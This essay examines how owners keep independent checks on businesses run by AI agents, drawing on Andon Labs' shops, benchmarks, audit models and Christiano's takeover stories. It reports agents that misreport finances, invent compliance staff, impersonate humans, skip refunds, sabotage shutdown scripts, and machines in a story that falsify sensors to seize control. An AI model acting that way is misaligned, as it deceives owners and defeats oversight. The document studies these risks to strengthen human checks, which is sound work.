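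The yearly payment stops being an outside signal once the agent can borrow and delay bills, because it no longer has to earn the money. The star ratings last longer because the agent can buy good ones only if it can write to customers and refund them. The sister's calendar lasts longest but is probably the least useful of the ten signals, since it measures only how fast parcels arrive.

The owner can easily recover most of the lost signals. The bank, the payment company and the courier still keep accurate records, including the payment company's record of refunds, and she can ask each of them for her own login. She can ask the suppliers to send her a copy of every statement, and have the email provider copy all incoming mail to an address the agent can't open. If she also keeps the sole right to borrow, the number of outside signals rises from one back to eight, and the agent still does all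 the work. She can't recover the monthly profit or the star ratings as outside signals, because the agent writes the profit figure and can still buy good ratings.

Some businesses have already reached the middle of this table. More than 600,000 businesses in eight European markets use Qonto for banking and bookkeeping, according to Anthropic's *How Qonto delegates financial admin for small businesses with Claude*, a customer story from the firm that supplies the model. In late 2025 Qonto built agents into its app that prepare payroll transfers, draft invoices and answer questions about the numbers. The customer still confirms each invoice before it goes out. But an owner who asks the agent how much money she has, instead of opening the account, gets the bank's information through the agent.

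### Signals that fail together

Even at the start, the owner's ten signals came from only five places. Five signals arrived in the bookkeeper's folder and two in the clerk's emails. If the bookkeeper was stealing, all five signals in the folder could be wrong in the same month.

Suppose an AI-run organization keeps four outside signals, and each has a 0.1 chance of being misleading in a given month. If they fail independently, all four are misleading with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or about once in 830 years. If there is also a 0.05 chance each month that a single cause, such as one stolen password, corrupts all four, the probability rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001, which is about 0.0501, or one month in twenty.

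| Number of signals | Chance that all fail, no shared cause | Chance that all fail, one cause can corrupt them all | Chance that all fail, one signal beyond that cause's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% | 1.45% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% | 0.51% |

When signals share a cause of failure, adding a second helps a great deal, but adding a fourth hardly helps. Making each signal more reliable doesn't help much either, because even if each one's own failure rate fell from one in ten to one in a hundred, all four would still fail together 5 per cent of the time. If one of the four is protected from the shared cause, joint failure becomes about ten times rarer. Two signals with nothing in common are better than four that share a password, because they fail together only 1 per cent of the time.

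The 0.05 is an invented figure, and a real owner would find the true value hard to estimate. Signals that fail together still agree with each other, so if an owner's four signals have never conflicted, they may all be sound or may all share one fault. She can at least list what they have in common, such as a mailbox, a bookkeeper, or an AI model that runs several of the agents involved, and then count the separate sources, which is more useful than counting the signals.

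### Vending machines in offices

Most of the public evidence about businesses run by AI agents comes from Andon Labs, the company behind the vending-machine price wars. It worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which a modified version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase as a failure. The shop lost money, and employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic and Andon Labs then updated the system and added one agent to design merchandise and another to act as chief executive. The business eventually became profitable and expanded to the offices in New York and London, according to the news site Observer.

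By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. According to its *Safety Report* (2025), total sales were more than $14,000 to over 500 users, but no agent made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, while people restocked the machines, helped with orders and handled refunds. Human reviewers also stopped at least one email from going out.

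In one episode, these people could see what the agent's own reports left out. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. When somebody asked whether this was viable, the agent sent Andon Labs an alert that listed the $1,000 as a major injection of cash and put the account balance at about $1,001. The alert also reported very high customer trust, which the agent had scored itself on a scale a customer had asked it to use. The goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40.

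A person could have checked the payment records in a minute to see whether the $1,000 had arrived. The alert included the cost of the goods, so the agent wasn't hiding the disaster. It asked for guidance and then cancelled the orders.

Andon Labs also had AI models monitor the agents' messages. The monitors read short, overlapping stretches of text, and the company acknowledges that they often can't verify whether an agent is telling the truth. Checking a bank statement or a shelf can settle questions that reading a longer transcript can't. For example, an Andon Labs agent had to buy items for attendees of a conference in June 2026. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the agent noted it had bought them when it hadn't, then rushed to order everything the night before, and the goods arrived just in time.

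### Andon Market

In spring 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models. The company's founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 into an account and gave Luna a card.

| | Who holds or records it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Andon Labs provided the money | Spends with a card |
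| Lease | Andon Labs | Uses the space |
| Payroll | Andon Labs employs the staff | Recruits staff and sets their shifts |
| Sales | The card system takes the payment | Enters each sale on an iPad |

Customers tell Luna, an AI agent that runs a boutique, what they want by telephone, and the agent creates the transaction, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. Luna therefore writes the description of each sale, but it needs a customer's card to record a payment. Luna also applied for a loan, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article drawing on Bloomberg. A loan would have raised the balance without any sales.

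Petersson (2026), one of the founders, showed the shop's dashboard in the talk *Vending-Bench*. Between 4 March and 22 June 2026, the balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612. The shop made 512 sales worth $17,194, and the AI model's usage cost $15,744.

These figures can be used to check Luna's own estimates of roughly $14,300 a month in running costs and $6,000 to $8,000 in revenue. If the sales money went into the same account and nobody added other money, $50,582 left the account in 110 days, or about $13,800 a month. Revenue since the opening on 1 April was about $6,200 a month. Both are close to Luna's estimates, so its bookkeeping was roughly accurate here. Luna also calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, and it was earning about $210.

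The balance makes the shop look healthier than it is, though. Three months' rent and the AI bill would come to $38,244, leaving about $12,300 of the money spent for everything else. Even if the shop had bought no stock or furniture, that would pay two full-time workers only about $13 an hour since the opening, well below the city's minimum wage. Andon Labs was therefore probably paying some of the bills with other money. If the AI bill was one of them, the shop had used up about $49,000 by June, not the $33,000 that the account shows. AI usage was also a large expense in Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour run, at about $2,800 compared with only $360 for the agents' real-world transactions.

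Later figures are harder to reconcile. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a September article in SFGate, a local news site, that puts the balance at $60,000. That is only $6,600 less than in June, although rent for those twelve weeks would have been around $20,000. Sales may have improved, but SFGate's reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and reported that revenue lagged far behind the AI bill. Perhaps Andon Labs put in more money or took over more of the costs. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report after four months of trading, puts the shop "down $62,000". That would leave $38,000 in the account, so the intended figure may have been "down to $62,000". No agent was involved in that discrepancy, but even a correct bank balance can be misreported.

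The staff are another outside source. One clerk told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that two customers came in during the first hour of his shift and neither bought anything. He also said that he was almost running the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. Andon Labs is his legal employer and handles personnel matters, so he can be frank. But Luna dismissed one of his colleagues in August, and its ability to dismiss staff gives it some influence over what they say about it.

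### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm soon afterwards, run by an agent named Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the café earned 44,000 kronor, about $4,659, in its first two weeks. Andon Labs had signed the lease, and Mona recruited two baristas, who took payments at the till.

One customer paid the café $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to put its name on a pastry for three months. If the revenue total includes both deals, they make up more than a quarter of it, and the café still had to brew the 300 coffees. PYMNTS also lists costs that the revenue figure leaves out. The agent missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. It also sent another supplier ten orders in 48 hours.

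By early June the café had spent about $15,000 with suppliers and taken in about $9,000 from customers, a loss of nearly $6,000 before fixed costs. The revenue was real, but an owner needed the suppliers' bills to see that the café was losing money.

The agent, Mona, affected what customers paid even though people ran the till. A customer wrote that someone had given him a 99 per cent discount and asked how to use it. Mona told him to mention it to the barista, who could key it in. The barista could have refused, which is one advantage of having a person at the till.

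Andon Labs replaced the model behind Mona, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the café's cumulative loss then shrank modestly. Petersson cautions against reading much into this, because Gemini had managed the café during the newspaper publicity around its opening and GPT took over in different circumstances. The losses are good evidence that the café was doing badly but much weaker evidence about which model was at fault. He calls this the "N=1 problem", since a real business happens only once. To get around it, he has begun copying moments from the real businesses into simulations that he can run many times.

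The café also received a non-commercial signal when it passed an examination by Sweden's labour inspectors, according to Lichtenberg. An inspector who visits the premises is harder for an agent to influence than an official who works by email. Mona impersonated a member of Andon Labs' staff when emailing officials about an alcohol licence, because it believed that they would give a human priority.

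### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. The standings list fifteen businesses, including a translation service and a printer of funeral programmes. All fifteen have lost money. Together they have made twelve sales and lost $2,742.

| Business | Sales | Loss |
|---|---|---|
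| Santa Picked Up | 4 | $177 |
| Rescheck Desk | 4 | $134 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $503 |
| Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | $104 |
| ClearLoad | 1 | $265 |
| Ten others | 0 | $1,559 |

Profit and sales rank these businesses differently. Exhibit Volume, which runs on an OpenAI model, leads the contest on profit so far with a loss of $18, but it has sold nothing. Santa Picked Up, which runs on an Anthropic model, has four customers and has lost nearly ten times as much. Cash is hard to fake, but over a few weeks it ranks an idle agent above one that is investing. With so few sales, the order could also easily be due to chance.

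Andon Labs is also the only public source for the two numbers shown for each business. An investor who wanted to rely on them would have to ask the same questions as the grinder shop's owner, starting with who can log in to the accounts.

### A score that a simulator keeps

Andon Labs also tests agents without risking real money. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, paying $2 a day for the site. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email and handles complaints. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

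This balance is easy to trace. The simulator creates the purchases, records them and passes the final figure to the researchers, and the agent learns the measure before it starts. Unless it breaks into the program, the agent can't write the record or choose a more flattering measure. But the score counts only cash, not stock left in storage on the last day, so an agent scores best by letting the shelves run empty as the year ends. A real owner would then have to refill them.

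The score also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. Petersson showed Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning as it weighed whether to pay a customer a $3.50 refund it had promised. Keeping the money would raise its balance by $3.50, just as spending $3.50 less on drinks would. Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of a simulation, so its score is a poor guide to how it would treat real customers.

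Epoch AI, a research organisation, also lists the results, but it takes them from Andon Labs' public leaderboard, so its listing is not independent confirmation. Epoch relays Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times the best model's score. In June, Petersson told Fortune that he didn't think humans could do much better than the agent running Anthropic's real vending machine. The two statements concern different machines, but the contrast is a reason for caution about both.

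Researchers at Princeton University built a similar test, CEO-Bench, in which an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. It starts with a million dollars, and the score is the cash that remains. The Decoder covered the results under the title *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. A simple set of rules with no AI beat nearly all the models. Nobody could have known this if each model had reported its own results, so the comparison depends on a score that the agent can't write.

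### The people who kept the accounts

Andon Labs' agents ran real businesses badly, but encouragingly, everybody could see it, because rent, wages, supplier bills and customers' payments all left records that the agents did not write. People had arranged this by signing the leases, employing the staff, providing the money and dealing with refunds. These cases show that outside signals survive when people keep them, but they provide very little evidence about a firm where an agent opens the accounts and hires the bookkeeper.

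Checking by hand also gets harder as a company grows. In 2025 Andon Labs, with seven vending machines, could still check almost every customer conversation this way, but a company with seven thousand machines could not.

Another limitation is that one small company, Andon Labs, ran nearly all of these cases and published most of the figures, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Reporters who visited the San Francisco shop provide a partial check. Andon Labs has published many of its own losses and its agents' lies even though it has something to sell, which is some reason to trust it. In September 2026 it announced Pion, a platform on which anyone can hand a business to agents with access to email, phone and banking. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list. Its customers will have to decide who besides the agents can see the bank account.

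### Work that does not end in a sale

All these businesses sell something, so an outsider eventually decides whether to pay. Much work is never tested this way. The people it serves may not pay, may have no alternative, or may belong to the same organization.

| Work | What the organization can count itself | Who outside could contradict the count | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Posts filled, disputes settled | Staff who leave, or a labour court | Months |
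| Compliance | Files reviewed | A regulator's inspection | Years, if ever |
| Public agency | Cases closed | Claimants who appeal | Months |
| Armed forces | Units rated ready | An opponent | Perhaps never |
| Research | Experiments finished | Another team that repeats them | Months or years |

A shop's cash reveals little about whether its personnel decisions are good, as Andon Market shows. For months its AI manager, Luna, approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. Employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna only replied with some version of "no worries". *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna then dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and somebody had to remind it. Colleagues could confirm the lateness,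 but in a shop that earns $210 a day, the takings would not clearly show whether the earlier leniency or the later dismissal was good management. Counting disputes instead would favor an agent that approved every request.

An agent can also invent compliance checks, which are meant to confirm that an organization follows its rules. When an Andon Labs founder asked one vending agent how it kept prices fair, it described a review process with a compliance officer and regular audits. When asked for names, it made up four people. An outsider could discover this by asking to meet them, but a reviewer who read only the agent's documents would have found nothing wrong.

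A compliance department can create its own outside signal by planting cases with known answers. If a manager slips 20 files, each with a deliberate violation, into the 2,000 that an agent reviews each month, and the agent finds 14 of them, its detection rate is about 70 per cent. The agent didn't write that figure, because the manager set the right answers beforehand. The method fails if the agent can recognise the planted files, as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests.

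In a public agency, even cash can be a misleading signal. Suppose an agent decides 10,000 benefit claims a month and wrongly refuses 1,000 of them, each worth 500 euros. The agency appears to save 500,000 euros, and every refusal counts as a closed case. If one in twenty of the wrongly refused claimants appeals, 50 cases reach a tribunal, where the agent can't decide the outcome. The tribunal's rulings are the best outside signal the agency has, but the agent can weaken it by writing refusal letters that make an appeal look hopeless. The agency could avoid relying on appeals by sending the tribunal 100 refusals picked at random.

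Armed forces rarely get a decisive test of their readiness for war, and when one comes it is too late to replace whoever was preparing them. They hold exercises, but an agent that plans the exercise, plays the opponent and scores the result controls both what happens and what is reported. An allied army that chooses its own tactics would be a better opponent, since it has no reason to let the agent win.

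Lichtenberg reports that Petersson advises large companies to let an AI system run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one to see where the AI fails. This would be a cheap and safe way to compare decisions, but a shadow copy sells nothing, so no customer or supplier reacts to what it decides. When its choices differ from the managers', someone has to judge who was right, usually without seeing what the shadow copy's choice would have led to.

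Research can lead to a product, but usually long after someone has had to judge the work. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude leads. The index put the share at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had made the ratings. No outside party, such as a bank or courier, records who led a project, so the ratings cannot be compared with an outside record.

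The figure may still be right, but a newer model could raise it either by leading more of the work or by rating such work more generously, and the two can't be told apart from the index alone. Human researchers could rate a random sample of the projects without seeing the models' ratings, which would give Anthropic a signal that Claude did not write. This would help readers outside Anthropic less, because Anthropic would choose both the raters and the projects. They would learn more if outside researchers drew the sample.

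## How agents could come to control the signals that remain

The grinder shop's owner went from one outside signal back to eight, mostly by asking the bank, the payment company and others to give her their records directly. She now has several websites to visit every month, and she has never found anything wrong on them. The agent can offer to check them for her. Such offers are sensible, but together they could take away most of her outside signals, even if neither she nor the agent intends it.

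| What changes | What it saves | What weakens |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps the books | A bookkeeper's salary | The bookkeeper's check of the ledger against the bank's records |
| It summarises the outside records for the owner | Two hours of her time a month | The bank's and courier's records, which she stops reading |
| It chooses the suppliers and the bank | Some of the shop's costs | Suppliers' statements and her own login |
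| It proposes the yearly targets | An accountant's fee | The payment below which she would replace it |
| The accountant, the bank and the suppliers use agents too | Their staff costs | The independence of their records and checks |

Once the agent keeps the books, the owner may naturally start reading its summaries instead of the websites. If she values her time at 30 euros an hour, this saves her 720 euros a year. The websites are still accurate, but they protect her only when she logs in, and each summary that proves right makes checking the next one seem more wasteful. Two years without a serious discrepancy are weaker evidence than they seem. If the chance of one were 2 per cent each month, she would still see 24 clean months in a row 62 per cent of the time.

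Suppose a shop owner lets an AI agent choose her suppliers. Half of them mail her paper statements, and these same firms take a day longer to answer an order. If the agent replaces slow suppliers, it will drop these first, and she will lose their statements although nobody intended that. The agent also moves the shop's money to a bank that charges 15 euros a month less, and registers its own mailbox as the contact. She can still log in to the old account, but it is empty.

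The workshop's owner had a rule to replace any manager that paid her less than 70 a year. In January the agent managing the workshop explains that the shop needs new machines, and proposes to pay her 40 this year and 100 next year. This may well be best for the shop. But if she agrees, she will judge the payment against a plan the agent wrote, and the agent can propose another plan next January.

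Meanwhile, the shop's accountant has started using an AI agent to read her clients' ledgers, and the suppliers' agents settle disputed bills with the shop's agent by email. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that interactions between different organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. The owner can undo the earlier changes herself by reading the websites again and moving the account back, but she has no say in what software her accountant or her bank uses.

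### Doing the work and checking it

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of doing work is falling much faster than the cost of checking it. This is a reason to expect a steady supply of such savings.

The model gives each task two costs. The *cost to automate* is c_A(i) = i/K, where i ranks tasks from 0 (easiest to automate) to 1 (hardest), and K is computing power combined with accumulated knowledge. Agents take over a task when this cost falls below the human wage w. The *cost to verify* is c_H(i) = w·t(i)/S, where t(i) is the delay before the real outcome appears and S is the checker's experience. Delay raises this cost because somebody has to answer for the result until then. People can afford to check a task if the cost to verify stays below a budget B.

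Suppose w/S is 2 euros per day of delay and B is 100 euros. Checking whether a parcel arrives within five days then costs 10 euros, and checking whether the customer returns the grinder within a month costs 60. Checking whether the burrs last 1,000 days costs 2,000, which is more than B, so nobody does it. Doubling the computing power doubles the share of tasks that agents can do more cheaply than people, up to 100 per cent, but it doesn't change the cost of these three checks.

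The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that this difference can understate how much agents can do unchecked. Suppose agents can cheaply do seven of a shop's ten tasks, and people can afford to check six tasks, including only four of those seven. The gap is 0.1, but agents can cheaply do three tasks, a share of 0.3, that people can't afford to check.

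In the model, checking also gets harder over time, because people learn to check by doing the work. If experience fades at a continuous rate of 20 per cent a year, a bookkeeper who stops keeping books has 37 per cent of her experience left after five years. Checking the agent's ledger then costs 2.7 times as much, if her wage stays the same.

Catalini and colleagues did not measure these costs. The gap widens in their model because they assume that computing power can grow without limit while human experience can't. They rely mainly on laboratory tests by other researchers. In one, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers told it to allow the shutdown. Such tests show that an agent may depart from its instructions, but they don't measure the cost of catching it.

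The two costs may also be connected. Reid and colleagues point out that agents have improved quickly at programming because software can check a program and errors surface soon, which gives developers a good training signal. Agents struggle most where nobody can check the work immediately, as in law. So a task that is expensive to verify may also be expensive to automate, which would narrow the gap. But an owner might give an agent such a task anyway, because bad work there takes years to show.

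The model also allows for tasks where checking is much easier than doing, such as finding a mathematical proof. A bank balance is similarly easy to check, since its owner can read it in a minute however much work went into earning the money.

### Who chooses the check

If an owner checks the same work in several ways, an agent gains less by lying about it. Su (2026) tries to quantify this in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*. In the model, an agent reports whether each task succeeded, and the owner has K checks. Check k catches a false report with probability s_k, independently of the others, so a false report passes all of them with probability (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_K). Su claims in Theorem 3 that the *gaming rate*, the share of claimed successes that are false, is at most this product, provided that the agent doesn't benefit from a false report once a check has caught it.

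Suppose an electrician who opens repaired grinders catches nine bad repairs in ten, the test bench catches five in ten, and a phone call to the customer catches one in ten. If every repair goes through all three, 4.5 per cent of false reports go undetected.

The proof establishes slightly less than the theorem claims. It limits the share of false reports that are accepted, but the share of accepted reports that are false also depends on how much of the work is good. Suppose only 20 of 100 repairs are good, the agent reports all 100 as good, and it loses only its bonus when a check catches a false report. If the checks catch 80 per cent of the false reports, 16 are accepted along with the 20 true ones, so 44 per cent of accepted reports are false, compared with the 20 per cent the theorem allows. The theorem's limit holds if at least half of the repairs are good.

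More seriously, Su treats the strength of the checks as something the owner sets, and he admits that his independence assumption fails if the agent can influence which channel checks it. In the shop, the agent books the electrician, so it could leave doubtful repairs to be checked only by the phone call. Then 90 per cent of the false reports would go undetected instead of 4.5 per cent, although nobody had tampered with a check. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to cheat, for example if it books the electrician for quiet weeks when only simple repairs come in. Su recommends choosing at random which reports to check, since predictable audits are practically useless against an agent that wants to cheat. The owner has to make the random choice herself.

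Su's simulation also shows why an owner might drop the checks. Without them, the value produced per unit of resources rose by 14 per cent, so an owner who looked only at the running costs would have seen a saving. But when Su also counted the agent's pay, including bonuses for false claims, the owner did 8.7 per cent worse. Su programmed the simulated agents to respond to checks, so the simulation illustrates his theory but doesn't test it.

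Su also gave 60 short tasks to real language models, in 240 runs. Their claimed successes exceeded their verified successes by one task. That is reassuring about short tasks with an outside check, but Su expects more false claims in long deployments where the agent controls its own reporting, which his experiment couldn't test.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

If the accountant's agent and the shop's agent run on the same model, the accountant's agent may overlook what the shop's agent got wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about AI systems that review code written by other AI systems. A reviewer that has only the code can check whether it is consistent, but not whether it does what somebody wanted. Similarly, an accountant's agent that reads only the ledger can check whether the entries agree with each other, but not whether they match what happened.

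Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially accurate models and those that share a developer or base architecture. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that, on one leaderboard in the 2025 study, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If each question had four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

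*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8 per cent. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging reduces it by 32 per cent. Some of the models' correlation would arise even among careful, independent forecasters, because they would all tend to misjudge surprising events. The human figures come from different research, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

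A second reviewer reports some problems that the first did not, and more of them if it is a different model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* measured the overlap between two reviewers' findings as the share of all their distinct findings that both reported. The overlap was 52.2 per cent for two reviews by the same model and 37 to 46 per cent for different models. So if each reviewer reports 100 problems, a second review by the same model adds about 31 new ones, and a review by a different model adds 37 to 46. These figures cover only reported problems, so we can infer little from them about the problems that both reviewers miss.

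Even a fresh copy of the same agent could catch some honest mistakes if the owner gave it the ledger. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave errors uncorrected in their own output but catch the same errors when they are presented as someone else's work.

This works much less well against an agent that wants to deceive, because it can practice on a rented copy of the accountant's model, just as it could test the shop's listing on the model that customers' buying agents use. A different model is harder to practice on if the agent doesn't know which one it is, but no model can tell how much money is in the bank from a false ledger alone.

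### Christiano's two stories

Christiano's 2019 story, which Hanson disputed, describes what might happen if AI systems across a whole society pursued goals that are easy to measure. In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, Clarke (2020) criticises the story for leaving unclear why people couldn't correct course once they noticed the problem, and how bad the result would be. He suggests five things that could prevent a correction. Anyone who gave up the systems while others kept them would fall behind, and people who profit from the systems would lobby against limits. It might be unclear for a long time whether the systems do more harm than good. Society might come to depend on them, and the systems might resist correction.

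Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the essay, thought that dependence and resistance were the main reasons to expect people to get stuck. He was less worried by Clarke's suggestion that tampering with measurements would be harder to catch if AI systems did it, since researchers can inspect a model's inner workings more easily than a human brain. Another commenter replied that it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post, because one can ask the editor or other editors.

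In a story Christiano published in 2021, machines run factories, finance and defence. People no longer understand what the machines do, so they judge them by measured results. At first the machines falsify these measurements in recognisable ways. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter that doesn't correspond to any revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city, but they corrupt the communications so that everything looks fine.

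People respond sensibly by penalising any result that later turns out to be false, auditing the auditors and installing more cameras. These fixes work for years. But machines build and maintain the new sensors, and eventually people can find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons only by asking another machine. People also train watchdogs to be suspicious, but the watchdogs always find something alarming, so people stop listening to them. In the end the machines take over the sensors and replace their data with good news, and the people who might have objected are dead or powerless.

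Christiano did not present this story as his forecast. He assumed that trustworthy AI was harder to build, society coped better and the outcome was worse than he expected. He guessed that the story was at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He doubted that society would be so competent, and thought a messier breakdown, with AI systems committing widespread fraud, was also likely. He expected some researchers to find the story very implausible because they think AI systems would acquire other goals and turn on people earlier.

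For most of the 2021 story, the results are real. People live in beautiful new homes, and their investments pay out. In that world, the shop's owner could withdraw and spend her 70 every year, and every signal she had would be correct until the last day. Withdrawing the cash would protect that money, but it would not help her predict what was coming. The ending also requires every sensor to fail together without leaving a trace, which is much easier when the same kinds of machine built them all.

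### Outsiders with money to lose

Both stories mostly leave out people who keep their own records because they would lose money without them. A lender, for example, knows whether the shop repays its loan. If it has lent 100,000 euros, a 500-euro visit to the workshop pays for itself if it cuts the chance of losing the whole loan by half a percentage point. Lenders also look for the faults that worry the owner, such as inflated sales and hidden debts. But if the loan is secured on the owner's flat, the lender has less reason to check the shop.

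Tax authorities are better placed to catch an agent that hides sales than one that invents them. Where shops charge value added tax, a café that buys a grinder can claim back the tax on it, so the café's claim should match the shop's return. If the agent hides the sale and keeps the money, they won't match. If the agent invents sales, the authority receives tax on them and has less reason to investigate. At a rate of 20 per cent, inventing 100,000 euros of sales would cost the shop 20,000 euros in tax. But if a sham business buyer claims that tax back, the authority pays out and then has a reason to investigate.

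Short sellers profit when they expose a lie. They borrow shares, sell them and buy them back later, so they gain if the price falls in between. The firm that published the count of Luckin Coffee's customers was a short seller, and it would have lost money if the price had kept rising. Short sellers ignore the grinder shop because it has no shares to borrow. Its rivals have a reason to watch it, and they know what repairs cost, so they would notice an impossible price. But they may spread false rumours or join the agent's cartel. Staff see the most, as the clerk at Andon Market did, but an agent that hires and dismisses them can punish them for being honest, and a firm run mainly by agents has few staff.

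Insurers matter most for harm that falls on other people. Suppose a safety check costs 2,000 euros and cuts the chance of a 10,000-euro fire from 30 per cent to 5 per cent. The check is worth doing, because it saves society 2,500 euros on average. But if the shop would bear only 40 per cent of the damage, the check saves the shop only 1,000 euros, so the shop won't pay for it. Pinter's firms bought too little checking when they shared a risk, and Catalini and colleagues reach the same conclusion about firms that don't bear the full cost of their agents' failures. They recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance. Firms would then compete to sell results that they guarantee with their own money, and would need good evidence to price the guarantee.

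Catalini and colleagues also expect that a few firms with large balance sheets would end up doing most of this work. The shop's customers would then have someone to compensate them, but there would be fewer separate checkers.

Outsiders can also refuse to deal with an agent. Su notes that a bank may require a human signature, whatever authority the owner has given her agent. That rule alone would have stopped the agent from moving the shop's account without her.

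These outsiders will use agents too, which will weaken some of their checks more than others. A tax authority's agent that matches the café's claim against the shop's return has two records from different sources, and comparing them takes no judgment. This check works even if all three agents run on the same model, as long as the café's agent and the shop's don't agree to lie. A lender's agent that judges whether the shop's business plan is convincing has only what the shop's agent wrote, and the shop's agent may be able to predict what the lender's model finds convincing. An insurer's agent that checks photographs of the workshop falls between these two cases, and is much more reliable if someone from the insurer takes the photographs.

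Losing money also corrects mistakes, but slowly. A lender whose agent approves bad loans will notice when borrowers stop paying, and will change its agent or go out of business. A borrower it misjudged will probably have trouble borrowing from lenders that use different systems. But if ten lenders rely on the same model, a shop that fools one can borrow from all of them, and they all find out in the same month. Hanson's expectation that agency losses stay modest depends on outsiders such as these lenders catching cheats one at a time.

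### The price of keeping an anchor

The simplest safeguard is still for the owner to log in to the bank herself, which takes perhaps fifteen minutes a month. If she wants the agent to bring her the statement, the bank could sign it electronically, so that any change would invalidate the signature. Catalini and colleagues expect such *provenance*, meaning proof of where a record came from, to make checking much cheaper. A signature can't show that a statement is missing, so she still has to notice when one doesn't arrive.

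Separating duties costs more because somebody has to do the second job. She could have one agent pay the bills and another record them from the bank's data, with neither able to use the other's accounts. This catches mistakes and makes fraud harder, though the agents might still cooperate, particularly if they share a model. Separation also delays payments when the two agents disagree. She should keep the right to change the bank, the auditor or the yearly target, since each change can remove a check. She makes such decisions perhaps twice a year, so keeping them takes very little of her time.

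For the same money, having a person count the spare parts on the shelf is usually a better check than having another model read the ledger. The owner also needs someone who can still do the work. For a day or two of pay each year, her old bookkeeper could rebuild one randomly chosen month of accounts from the bank's records, which would check the agent's work and keep the bookkeeper in practice.

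An occasional full audit covers what the routine checks miss. Suppose an audit costs 4,000 euros. Suppose also that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that a new hidden problem begins, which costs the shop 15,000 euros a year until an audit finds it. At the end of each year, the owner decides at random whether to hold an audit.

| Chance of an audit each year | Average yearly cost of audits | Average yearly loss from hidden problems | Total |
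|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 1,500 | 5,500 |

With these invented figures, tossing a coin to decide whether to audit is cheaper than auditing every year. The agent mustn't see the result of the toss, and the auditor has to contact the bank and the suppliers directly, as the auditors of Parmalat eventually did. The audit also has to start from a list of suppliers that the agent didn't compile, or it will miss any the agent left out.

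### Observations that would show which way things are going

Agents could run most of a business without controlling the evidence about it, so the number of tasks they do is a poor measure of that control. The owner would learn more from the following facts.

| What to look at | Control may be passing to the agent | Control is staying with the owner |
|---|---|---|
| When she last read an outside record without the agent | More than a year ago | This month |
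| Disagreements between the agent's reports and outside records | Nobody compares them | A few, with explanations that hold up |
| The last change of bank, auditor or target | The agent proposed it, and a direct record disappeared | Every direct record survived it |
| Errors that she plants in the accounts | The accountant finds fewer each year | The accountant keeps finding most of them |
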